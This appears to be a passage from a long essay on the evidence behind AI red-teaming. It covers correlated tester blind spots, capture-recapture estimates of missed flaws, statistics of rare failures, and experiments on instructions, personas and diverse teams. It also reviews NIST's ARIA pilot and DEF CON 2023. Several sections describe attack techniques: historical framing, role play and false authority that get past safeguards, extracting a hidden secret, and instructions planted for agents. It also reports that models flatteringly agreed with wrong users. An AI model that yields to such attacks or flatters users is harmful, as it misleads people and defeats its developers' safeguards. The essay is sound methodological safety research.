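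Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

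Six of the programs never failed, and the worst still succeeded on 99 percent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all affected programs from both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain the pattern. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several of these faults. One possible explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when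 asked which parts were most difficult.

Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small application and mostly inexperienced programmers, and they did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The evidence is indirect for red teams, because writing a program is a different task from finding flaws in one, but it is a good reason not to assume that testers who work separately have different blind spots.

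The call handlers show how this can happen without any contact between testers. Each has a 0.275 chance of finding a flaw, averaged over the two flaws. That average alone would suggest that the pair should find 2 × (1 − 0.725²) = 0.95 flaws. They actually find 0.85, because both are weak on carbon monoxide. The call handler and the gas engineer have the same averages but find 1.05, because each is strong where the other is weak.

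Software reliability researchers have worked out the general case. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* builds on a 1985 result by Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that even independently developed programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Using different development methods reduces these joint failures, and in theory can make them rarer than independence would imply. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to the search for faults, which is closer to what a red team does.

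This problem matters more now that AI makes extra attempts easy. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing programs, and that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. A red team can likewise run one attacking model thousands of times. Those runs may differ in wording, but they share the same training, so the same kinds of attack may be missing from all of them. A second model, a different set of instructions or a person with different knowledge could add more than another thousand runs would.

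### Estimating what two teams missed

Two teams that search the same system separately can use the overlap between their findings to estimate what share of its flaws they have found, even without a full list of flaws. Biologists count animals in a similar way. As *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* explains, they catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain undiscovered, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

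Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30 percent. If it found 30 percent of all the flaws, its 15 findings imply a total of 50. The general formula is

estimated total = (flaws found by team 1 × flaws found by team 2) / flaws found by both

or 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. The teams found 29 different flaws between them (20 + 15 − 6), which leaves an estimated 21 unseen.

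A small change in the number of shared flaws changes the estimate a lot. With 4 flaws in common it would be 75, and with 8 it would be about 38. Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw, which is harder when testing a language model than when testing ordinary software. If one team gets OLMo to summarise a fictitious Nevada law and another gets it to invent a court ruling, a strict judge would count two flaws, while a lenient one would count a single flaw found by both teams.

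Even with perfect records, the estimate can be badly wrong if the teams' skills are related. Suppose a system has 80 flaws, 40 like the billing flaw and 40 like the carbon monoxide flaw. Two teams with the call handler's chances would find about 22 each, with about 10 in common. The formula gives a total of 48, far below the true 80, because both teams tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. If one team has the gas engineer's chances instead, each team still finds about 22, but with only about 2 in common, and the estimate jumps to 242.

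The estimate is therefore too low when teams share blind spots and too high when they specialise in different areas. A large overlap in their findings can mean that the teams have found nearly everything or that they think alike, while a small overlap can mean that many flaws remain or that the teams looked in different places. If there is no overlap, the formula gives no estimate.

More elaborate models are designed to allow for such differences. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* sorts the models by what they assume about the chances of finding each defect. The simplest assumes that all defects are equally easy to find and all inspectors equally good at finding them. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the defect estimates were substantially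 too low. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* tested the models on inspections of real software requirements documents. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

That is probably the best use for red teams as well. An estimate of 21 unseen flaws is a reason to keep looking, but it would be a mistake to stop because the estimate had fallen to 2. The teams should also submit their lists before comparing notes, since sharing leads early would increase the overlap and make the search look more complete than it is.

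### What a failure proves

One successful attack proves that a failure is possible under the test conditions. It disproves a claim that the system never fails in that way, but it does not show how often the failure occurs.

A persistent team can expose even rare failures. If a failure has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring on each attempt, a team that makes 1,000 attempts has a 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent, chance of seeing it at least once. After 3,000 attempts, the chance is 95 percent. Whether a red team reports a failure depends on how many attempts it makes as well as on how fragile the system is. A team that reports more failures in this year's model than in last year's may have made more attempts this year.

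Counting attempts helps estimate how often a system fails, but a single observed failure still leaves a wide range of possible rates. If one failure occurs in 1,000 random trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. That range is consistent with both a developer's claim that the failure is negligible and a critic's claim that it is common.

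Picking the most successful prompt from a set also tends to overstate its success rate. Suppose a team writes 50 prompts, runs each ten times and reports the one that worked best. If every prompt really has a 10 percent success rate, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will succeed three or more times. The team would then report a success rate of 30 percent or higher for a prompt that is no better than the rest. Running the chosen prompt again and calculating its rate from only the new runs removes this bias.

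Attackers can also try again, so an attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 tries. The chance per question is relevant for an ordinary user who asks only one, but the risk from an attacker depends on the chance that they succeed before they give up or the company blocks them.

### What a clean result proves

Finding no failures is also evidence if the trials are a random sample of the use in question. Suppose the gas supplier draws 300 messages at random from those that report a leak, and the assistant transfers all of them. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The supplier can therefore put an upper bound of about 1 percent on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence.

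Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the bound. The supplier would need about 30,000 trials without a failure for a bound of 1 in 10,000, and about three million for 1 in a million. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also say that combining separately written versions of the software does not solve the problem, because experiments cannot confirm that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates.

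The shortcut does not apply directly to red-team attempts, because they are not a random sample of use. Testers may see a much higher failure rate than customers would, or a lower one if they leave out something customers do every day. Popov and Littlewood's *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies software whose tasks vary in difficulty. The failure rate of any such system depends on the mix of tasks it receives, and a red team chooses its own mix.

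Repeated runs can make a sample look larger than it is. One of Farley's reports at DEF CON used 20 prompts with 25 runs each. If a similar test produced no failures, its 500 runs would be good evidence about those 20 prompts, but as evidence about other prompts they would be closer to a sample of 20, for which the upper bound is about 14 percent.

Random sampling has the opposite weakness, since it can miss rare situations. If one customer message in 1,000 describes symptoms of carbon monoxide poisoning, a random sample of 300 messages has a 74 percent chance of containing none. The gas engineer would think to test for them right away. The supplier needs both the engineer, to discover the problem, and a record of customers' messages, to estimate how often it arises.

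### What else a verdict needs

To judge whether a risk is acceptable, the supplier needs to know how often the failure occurs in real use, how severe the consequences are, how much the system will be used, and what users would have done without it. A red team's finding may help estimate the first two, but it is rarely enough to establish either.

The number of failures depends on exposure as well as the failure rate. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means one failure a year for a system that handles 1,000 relevant messages a year, and 1,000 a day for one that handles a million a day. Knight and Leveson similarly converted the number of tests of their radar programs into operating time. Each test represented an unusual event, so if such events happened every ten minutes, a million tests would correspond to about twenty years of operation.

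The alternative matters because some failures would have happened anyway. With both counted over a year, the number of failures that a system adds is

exposure × (failure rate with the system − failure rate without it)

After its repair, the gas supplier's assistant would miss about two of the 60 leaks a year that customers mention in billing complaints. If the staff who used to read these messages overlooked 10 percent of the leaks, they missed six a year, so the assistant would prevent about four misses. If those customers would otherwise have phoned an operator who misses only 1 percent, the assistant would add about one missed leak a year. The red team's finding is the same in both cases, but the decision about the assistant could reasonably differ.

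The same comparison applies to deliberate misuse. A chatbot that explains how to pick a simple lock adds little if the instructions are in any library, but one that corrects a novice's mistakes may make a real difference even if every fact is public. Testers would have to compare what people can do with the chatbot to what they can do with the books and search engines they already have, because a transcript of the chatbot's answer wouldn't show the difference.

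Judging severity also requires evidence from outside the exercise. Some customers whose leak the assistant misses will smell gas again and phone, while others will go to bed. The supplier can check its accident records to see how the outcomes differ, and whoever can approve the launch must then decide how many missed leaks a year are too many.

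## Controlled experiments on who tests and how they are instructed

The coverage formula takes each tester's chance of finding each flaw as given. Researchers can test whether those chances depend on a tester's background or instructions by changing one of these and keeping everything else the same. They also have to decide what counts as "finding more".

Most experiments report attack success rates, although the case for diverse teams is mainly that they find more kinds of flaw. Suppose three people each send the gas supplier's assistant 20 messages. The first gets it to overlook a leak in nine billing complaints, which is a high success rate but only one kind of flaw. The second succeeds only three times but finds three kinds of flaw: a missed leak, a missed case of carbon monoxide poisoning and a wrong emergency number. The third gets a reply that advises opening a window and waiting until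 morning. A gas engineer would call that a failure and a web designer might not, so the third tester's score depends on who judges it.

### Changing only the instructions

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much the instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that were automated. The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including their length, how narrowly they named a risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. One exercise asked people to make the AI behave badly, while some automated methods used prompts of more than 500 words. Two exercises could therefore test the same system for the same harm but give testers very different instructions.

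The researchers took five sets of instructions from real exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and to autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest added a request for steps to make the poison ricin.

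The same attacking model then wrote 100 prompts from each set, and a standard procedure refined them against each of five target models. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored every reply out of ten, and six or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or narrow risk | 0.183, 0.161, 0.173 |
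| Short, medium or long | 0.180, 0.149, 0.192 |
| With or without worked examples | 0.217, 0.144 |
| With or without definitions of harm | 0.151, 0.187 |

The averages for level of detail combine opposite patterns for different types of harm. As the instructions became narrower, the success rate fell from 0.192 to 0.153 for harm to autonomy and from 0.146 to 0.125 for physical harm. For psychological harm it dipped from 0.207 to 0.160 and then rose to 0.227. Feffer and colleagues suggest that narrow instructions succeed less often than broad ones when developers have guarded heavily against the targeted harm. On GLM-5.2, one of the stronger models, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9 percent of the time and the narrowest only 5.3 percent. An organiser who cares most about poisons should still ask testers to focus on them, since a low success rate there is worth knowing.

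Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better once the statistical model adjusted for differences between targets, kinds of harm and original templates.

The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than the results for kinds of harm and levels of detail. The researchers assigned the kinds of harm and levels of detail, so they could compare versions of the same template. They couldn't do this for examples or definitions, because each of the five templates either had them or lacked them, and the rewriting left that unchanged. The seven-point advantage for examples therefore comes from comparing a few templates that also differed in tone, rules and suggested tactics, so better tactics could explain it. Testing the same template with and without examples would isolate their effect.

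Feffer and colleagues also compared how much the instructions and the target model affected attack success. Changing the kind of harm sought typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model. If an attack succeeds 17 percent of the time, those shifts would raise the rate to about 20 and 21 percent. The researchers conclude that the choice of what to look for matters nearly as much as the choice of model. This fits their data, but they tested only three kinds of harm and five models from two families, Mistral and GLM, and a more varied set of models might have differed more.

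All the attackers were language models. The researchers found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a more capable attacker, so the results are probably not specific to one model. But the results can't establish how people would behave. For instance, the researchers suspect that definitions lower the attackers' success by triggering refusals. A person who reads a definition of psychological harm has no refusal training, and might use the definition to think of cases they would otherwise have missed. People also get bored, talk to each other and draw on their own experience. Feffer and colleagues present their simulations as a reason to run studies with people, not as a replacement for them.

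### Matching testers to the people at risk

Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) is the largest experiment with human testers. In it, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Software generated instructions for each conversation, specifying which rule the tester should get the chatbot to break, how aggressively to try and what sort of user to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group for the chatbot to offend, such as Black women.

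The testers mostly produced what the instructions asked for. The most common themes were gender stereotypes, racial bias and medicine. In an earlier Anthropic exercise with more open instructions, the conversations clustered around help with malicious acts, and at DEF CON in 2023 many concerned passwords and personal data. None of the three sets of conversations fully overlapped with a sample that real users had flagged as bad. The exercises also used different models and testers, so the differences between them can't be attributed to the instructions alone. Still, they suggest that letting testers choose what to look for does not guarantee a broad search.

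Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people are better than outsiders at provoking offensive content about their own group. They planned for group members to make half of the attacks and outsiders the other half. Members got the chatbot to break at least one rule in 41 percent of conversations, compared with 35 percent for outsiders. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten (p = 0.10). Members got the chatbot to break the specific rule in their instructions in 26 percent of conversations, compared with 29 percent for outsiders (p = 0.30).

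Neither difference is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that matching has no effect. The first p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about one point worse for members to about 13 points better. The comparison also counts only successes, not kinds of flaw, so it would not show whether members found subtler stereotypes than outsiders did.

The newer *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, whom employers and others often treat as inferior. The participants used their experiences of discrimination to devise attacks on the model. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but also a greater sense of agency. The researchers had screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma.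 The study is good evidence that testers with direct experience of a stereotype have relevant knowledge and that using it can hurt them. It can't show that they find more than outsiders would, because it had no outsiders for comparison.

### Different judgements of the same answer

There is better evidence that people's backgrounds affect what they call harmful. In *STAR*, Weidinger and colleagues had members of the targeted group and outsiders rate conversations about hate speech and stereotypes. Members judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45 percent of cases, and outsiders in 39 percent (p = 0.01). The paper's text gives 30 percent for outsiders, but its tables give 38 or 39. Most of the difference came from hate speech, where the rates were 50 percent for members and 41 percent for outsiders. For stereotypes, they were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could easily be due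 to chance.

The gap between raters was six points, and so was the first gap between attackers, though the study measured the raters' gap more precisely. The data therefore do not show that background changes how people judge but not how well they attack.

Members were stricter than outsiders, and they also objected to different things. They more often objected when the chatbot alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge something offensive a user wrote. When two raters were far apart, a third read both explanations and gave another rating. Overall agreement was 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Some of the disagreement had little to do with identity. For example, raters differed on whether a story that contains a stereotype "promotes" it.

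With only two raters, researchers cannot tell whether a disagreement is personal or common to a group, so some collect many more ratings of each item. *SimBench* (2025) describes one such dataset, DICES-990, in which 173 people in the United States and India judged the last reply in 990 adversarial conversations, with about 72 responses per question. In one conversation, the chatbot tells a user, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to decide whether that was unsafe for any reason, and they could reasonably disagree. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports that demographic groups also differ in how they rate AI-generated images. Its raters could distinguish harm to themselves from harm to others and explain their answers in their own words.

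Automatic judges disagree as well. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) used a machine to expand a culturally diverse set of prompts that people had written to attack image generators. The expanded set's average success rate was 0.31, 0.36 or 0.12, depending on which of three image classifiers was used. The classifiers look for different things, so all three figures could be right, but a company could choose whichever suited it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that inconsistent judgements of harm make it hard to compare attack methods, models or safeguards.

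Testers' judgement also affects coverage, because a tester who doesn't recognise a harmful answer will move on without reporting it. This is a stronger argument for diverse raters than for diverse attackers, since a company could have one group attack the system and a more varied group read the transcripts.

### Experts and everyday users

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) compared experts with everyday users, both played by a language model. They started with an automated method that rewrites harmful requests in various attack styles, then told the model to rewrite the requests as a particular person would. Two personas were expert attackers, a political strategist and a historical revisionist, and two were ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. In other versions, the model invented a suitable expert or user for each request. They ran every version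 against six models, with up to 150 starting prompts.

| Persona | Attack success rate | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 0.21 | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Experts invented for each request | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| Users invented for each request | 0.160 | 0.670 |

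Expert personas raised the attack success rate, while everyday-user personas increased variety more. The historical revisionist persona did best by setting harmful requests in the past, which got them around the models' safeguards. Inventing a new expert persona for each request raised both success rate and variety.

However, the variety score measures how few words the prompts share. A hundred requests for the same dangerous recipe could score well if they used different vocabulary, so a high score is weak evidence that the prompts exposed different kinds of flaw. GPT-4o also judged the replies to attacks it had written. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that personas fall far short of real expertise and experience and can be stereotypical. A real yoga instructor may know about injuries, insurance or a difficult landlord, which a model might not associate with yoga.

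In a second study, 11 practitioners wrote their own personas. Those who wrote in the first person were more reluctant to push the model towards harmful content than those who invented a character. One said that writing "I" felt too close and made it hard not to hold back. The group was small, and the participants chose which type of persona to write, but an organiser could easily test the effect by assigning the type at random.

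Studies with real experts mostly lack a comparison group. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes an August 2024 workshop where clinicians and computer scientists worked together to find realistic medical prompts that could lead to harmful answers. It argues that clinicians can identify flaws that developers without clinical training may not recognise. This is very plausible, and the medical exercise by Chang and colleagues provides similar support. But neither exercise gave the same task to engineers alone, so neither shows how many flaws the engineers would have missed.

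### People against machines

The biggest comparison of manual and automated attacks is observational. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a site where the security firm Dreadnode hosts puzzles such as tricking a model into revealing a secret. The site's software verifies each solution, so the results don't depend on graders' judgement. Users who automated at least some of their work solved 69.5 percent of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked by hand.

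Users chose their own methods, and people who can write an attack script are probably more skilled to begin with. The researchers also inferred who was using automation from patterns in the logs. They began by labelling any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so the comparison partly reflects persistence. Only about 2 percent of individual attempts succeeded, so someone who made thousands had a large advantage whatever the method.

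The same problem makes the results for combined approaches hard to interpret. Users who relied only on automation solved 76.9 percent of their puzzles, while those who mixed it with manual work solved 63.1 percent. Adding manual work may have lowered their success rate, or people may have turned to a second method only when the first was failing. On some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand did so about five times faster than those who used automation.

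*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the opposite ranking. It compared a public competition with an automated search on 29 scenarios that tested defences for AI agents. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, but up to about 500 people attempted each one, while the search had a single run. With that many people, at least one would probably succeed even if each had only a small chance. The result shows that a crowd can break these defences, but not that a person is a better attacker than the search.

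In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI made a more direct comparison for its automated attacker, using scenarios in which people had planted instructions in material that an AI agent would read. The researchers removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red and an ordinary model, GPT-5.5, write new ones for the same scenarios. According to a footnote, the outcome doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general.

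That caution is justified because in all three comparisons, someone had already decided what the attacker should achieve. The comparisons measure how well people and machines reach a known target, which is useful for checking a safeguard, but not who would think of asking about carbon monoxide.

### People with AI help

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, ran a controlled experiment on combining human testers with AI tools. They asked 71 students, most with no experience of red-teaming, to find failures in an AI shopping assistant. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with tools that suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. About half started with the tools and half without, so practice should not favour either condition.

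With AI help, the average success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent. Thirty students did better, six did worse, and the other 35 had no success with or without it. The students also made more attempts, 310 instead of 248, but that increase is too small to explain the higher success rate.

With AI help, the average student tried more attack strategies (3.3, compared with 2.5 without help) but explored about the same number of failure types (2.6, compared with 2.4). As a group, the students covered every strategy and every failure type on the researchers' list in both conditions, so the help added no new categories. Broadening each tester's search would therefore matter a lot to a company with two testers and much less to one with 70. However, the list had only eight failure types, so it may have been too coarse to show new flaws within a category.

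The AI's suggestions could also narrow what students try. Six students said they had started copying the style of the AI's prompts, and one wondered whether seeing examples early had limited their thinking. Worked examples, which were associated with higher success in the simulations by Feffer and colleagues, may have the same drawback. An organiser could let people explore on their own before showing them examples.

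Some of the increase in success may come from a change in how the students judged their attacks. They decided for themselves whether an attack had worked, and when they had AI help, they saw the AI's assessment first. With that help, they rated 43 percent of their attempts as high or critical in severity, compared with 14 percent when they worked alone. They also submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. But they did not always accept the AI's assessment. It flagged 275 of the 310 attempts as having exposed a failure, and the students counted only 51 as successes. Park and colleagues recommend that future studies have experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help. Until a study does this, the threefold increase is best read as an upper estimate of how much the tools improved the attacks themselves.

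### The missing experiment on diverse teams

There is almost no direct experimental evidence that demographic or disciplinary diversity widens a red team's coverage. The main test of demographic background, the comparison of attackers in *STAR*, found no significant difference and did not count the kinds of flaw found. There seems to be no published experiment that gives mixed and single-discipline teams the same system and the same amount of time. None of these studies compares a team with the same number of people working alone.

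This is a gap in the evidence, not evidence against diverse teams. It may exist partly because mixed teams are still uncommon in research. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who red-team language models, none of whom had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically for red-teaming.

The experiment would be simple. The gas supplier could recruit 40 call handlers and 40 gas engineers and randomly form 20 mixed pairs, ten pairs of call handlers and ten pairs of engineers. Each pair would get the same instructions, version of the assistant and number of hours. Judges who did not know which pair had sent a report would decide what counted as a failure, merge duplicates and count the different flaws each pair found.

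The mixed pairs would contain as many engineers and as many call handlers as the other 20 pairs combined, so a higher average could not come simply from having more people from the profession that is better at testing. To show whether talking to a partner helps, another 40 people could work alone, with the judges combining their lists two at a time. At a full day per person, this experiment would need fewer hours of testing than the 1,614 in *STAR*.

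## Results from public exercises and the NIST pilot

Records of real exercises show what crowds of testers chose to attack, how many of their reports the judges accepted, and how much the results depend on the kind of test. They cannot show whether a mixed team finds more problems, because organisers seldom assign testers to teams at random. The clearest evidence of how the kind of test affects results comes from ARIA 0.1, a pilot in which NIST put the same applications through three kinds of test in the autumn of 2024.

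### Three tests of the same application

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications. All were chatbots built for one of three scenarios:

- TV Spoilers. The chatbot discusses a television series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand in for private data, trade secrets and dangerous information.
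- Meal Planner. The chatbot suggests food that fits the user's diet, allergies and budget. The risk under study is that a system serves some groups of users worse than others.
- Pathfinder. The chatbot helps to plan a trip. The risk is that it states something false with confidence, such as a three-hour flight from Los Angeles to Sydney.

*The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024) explains that NIST chose harmless subjects because it would not test with real personal data and needed substitutes that people would try to extract in the same way. However, developers probably work much harder to protect dangerous information than to protect the ending of a sitcom, so a chatbot that leaks spoilers may still withhold dangerous information.

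Each scenario had a guardrail, a rule that set out what the chatbot had to withhold and what it had to provide. For example, revealing a show's ending and refusing to discuss its theme song were both violations, so a chatbot could not do well by refusing everything.

The first test used three to eight preset prompts for each scenario. In the meal script, the user asks how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then repeats the question for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. In the second test, red-teamers tried to "break" the guardrails. In the third, the field test, people used the chatbot for an everyday purpose and then filled in a questionnaire. NIST planned to recruit these users from volunteers in the federal government, who may not be typical of the public. Testers did not know which application they were using.

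Annotators then read 508 dialogues and answered questions about each, such as whether the chatbot had broken its guardrail. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST turned the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. For red-teaming, NIST averaged the answers to each question, averaged those results into one score from the annotators and another from the red-teamers, and then averaged the two scores. Application A got 3.52 from the annotators and 2.24 from the red-teamers, so its red-teaming score was 2.88. The field test used medians for some of these steps, and the preset prompts had only the annotators' score because there was no tester to answer questions. An application's overall score is the highest of its three test scores.

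| Application and task | Preset prompts | Red-teaming | Field test | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns that comparing the applications is not meaningful because each had a different task. C's overall score is more than twice A's, but one chatbot planned meals and the other planned trips, and the scores are given without a margin of error. The table is therefore only useful for comparing scores within a row.

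Application A looked almost free of problems on preset prompts, but its problem score was four times as high under red-teaming. Application C did worst on preset prompts, better under red-teaming, and best with ordinary users. Application B had its highest problem score in the field test, so each application got its worst result from a different test. A company that tested A only with preset prompts would have thought it safer than the red team found it, and a company that relied on a red team for C would have seen little sign of its trouble with preset prompts.

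Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for C's result. Users may have overlooked faults that the annotators noticed, C may handle single automated prompts badly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. Their scores allow a partial check of the first reason. In C's field test, the users' score was 2.03 and the annotators' was 3.56, so users do seem to have been easier to please, although the two groups answered different questions. But 3.56 is still far below 6.30, so faults that users missed cannot explain most of the gap. For B, users were harsher than annotators, at 5.00 against 3.58.

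The annotators also answered more questions about the conversations with people than about the scripted ones, which could have distorted the comparison. Averaging only the five questions common to all three tests gives 0.72, 3.04 and 2.13 for A, and 6.30, 3.41 and 2.84 for C, so the reversal remains.

Sample size is a more serious problem. Greenberg and colleagues point out that C's high scores come from small samples, and the testers' answers for all three applications came from only 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. Because the overall score is the highest of the three test scores, a few questions about hamburgers determined C's. This rule is cautious, but it gives the most influence to the noisiest test. C's developer should run a longer and more varied script before acting on the 6.30.

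The pilot therefore shows that different tests can disagree about the same application, but it does not show which test is best. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) suggest using red-teaming to identify failures and field testing to determine to what extent they occur in regular use. NIST has continued with the approach and published a planning manual for such evaluations in September 2026.

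### When annotators cannot tell

The pilot also recorded how often trained annotators could not decide whether a chatbot had failed. NIST lists 964 judgements on guardrail violations, which is more than the number of dialogues, so some appear more than once. The annotators answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. In the other 223 cases they did not reach the question because they had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to an earlier one.

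Of the 741 judgements that did reach it, 15 percent were undecided. The violation rate was 25 percent if none of the undecided cases were violations and 40 percent if all of them were. Leaving them out gives 29 percent, but that single figure doesn't show the uncertainty. NIST also lists a smaller set of 267 "calibrated" judgements with no undecided cases, of which 49, or 18 percent, were violations. The lower rate may not be due to calibration, because the two sets may cover different dialogues. An organisation in NIST's position could have published either 29 or 18 percent as the failure rate.

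One of the preset scripts shows why the question can be hard to answer. The user asks not to hear anything about the sitcom *Friends* beyond episode 22 of season 4, and then asks about Monica's love interests. Naming Chandler would give away the end of that season, while leaving out an earlier boyfriend would withhold something the user was allowed to know. An annotator who had never watched the series would have to look this up. Red-teamers could have similar doubts about their own attacks, and NIST asked them in a questionnaire how often it was obvious that they had succeeded.

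### DEF CON 2023 and "security theater"

The best-known public exercise took place at DEF CON in August 2023, a year before the OLMo event. The AI Village organised it with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied language models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Anyone at the conference could queue for a turn, and SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states.

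The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and the judges accepted 2,702. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39 percent, but 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42.3 percent.

The 21 challenges drew very unequal attention. Participants held 2,350 conversations trying to extract a hidden credit card number and 1,668 trying to make a model do bad maths. Only 191 conversations tested whether a model overcorrects for minority groups, and 414 tested whether it behaves worse in languages other than English. A credit card number is a clear target, and a player knows at once whether the attack has worked. A player trying to show overcorrection has to ask similar questions about two groups and compare the answers. With points and a graphics card worth $4,500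 at stake, many people would sensibly choose the credit card challenge.

ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports the main result, that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into inaccuracies. The organisers' executive summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), adds that the most successful attacks were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting. Participants asked for a story or a role play, or wrote as if they were authorities on the subject, and the model agreed with them even when they were wrong. People who share their opinions with a chatbot do much the same without meaning harm, so they may lead it to tell them what they want to hear.

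It is harder to tell which of the crowd's findings the developers had not already reported, because the published conversations have no vendor labels and outsiders cannot check a failure against that vendor's disclosures. The systems were also unequal, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied models with extra layers of protection. The analysis was not fully separate from the companies either. Its authors included people from Cohere and Google, which both had models in the event, though they describe their work as independent.

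In a January 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues asked whether red-teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater", the latter being a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They found that exercises differed in their purpose, the version of the system tested, the testers' time and skills, and what anyone did with the results. The purpose was often vague, so a company can announce that it has red-teamed a model without outsiders being able to tell which risks it looked for or whether the results would have changed anything. Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be valuable, but they object to offering it as an answer to every risk.

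This criticism applies only partly to DEF CON 2023. Its 21 written challenges gave testers clearer targets than many exercises do, but the published results did not link failures to products that someone could fix. The organisers changed this the following year. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes how testers followed a process for reporting flaws in a single model, instead of trying one-off prompts on several, and all used the same open-source testing software.

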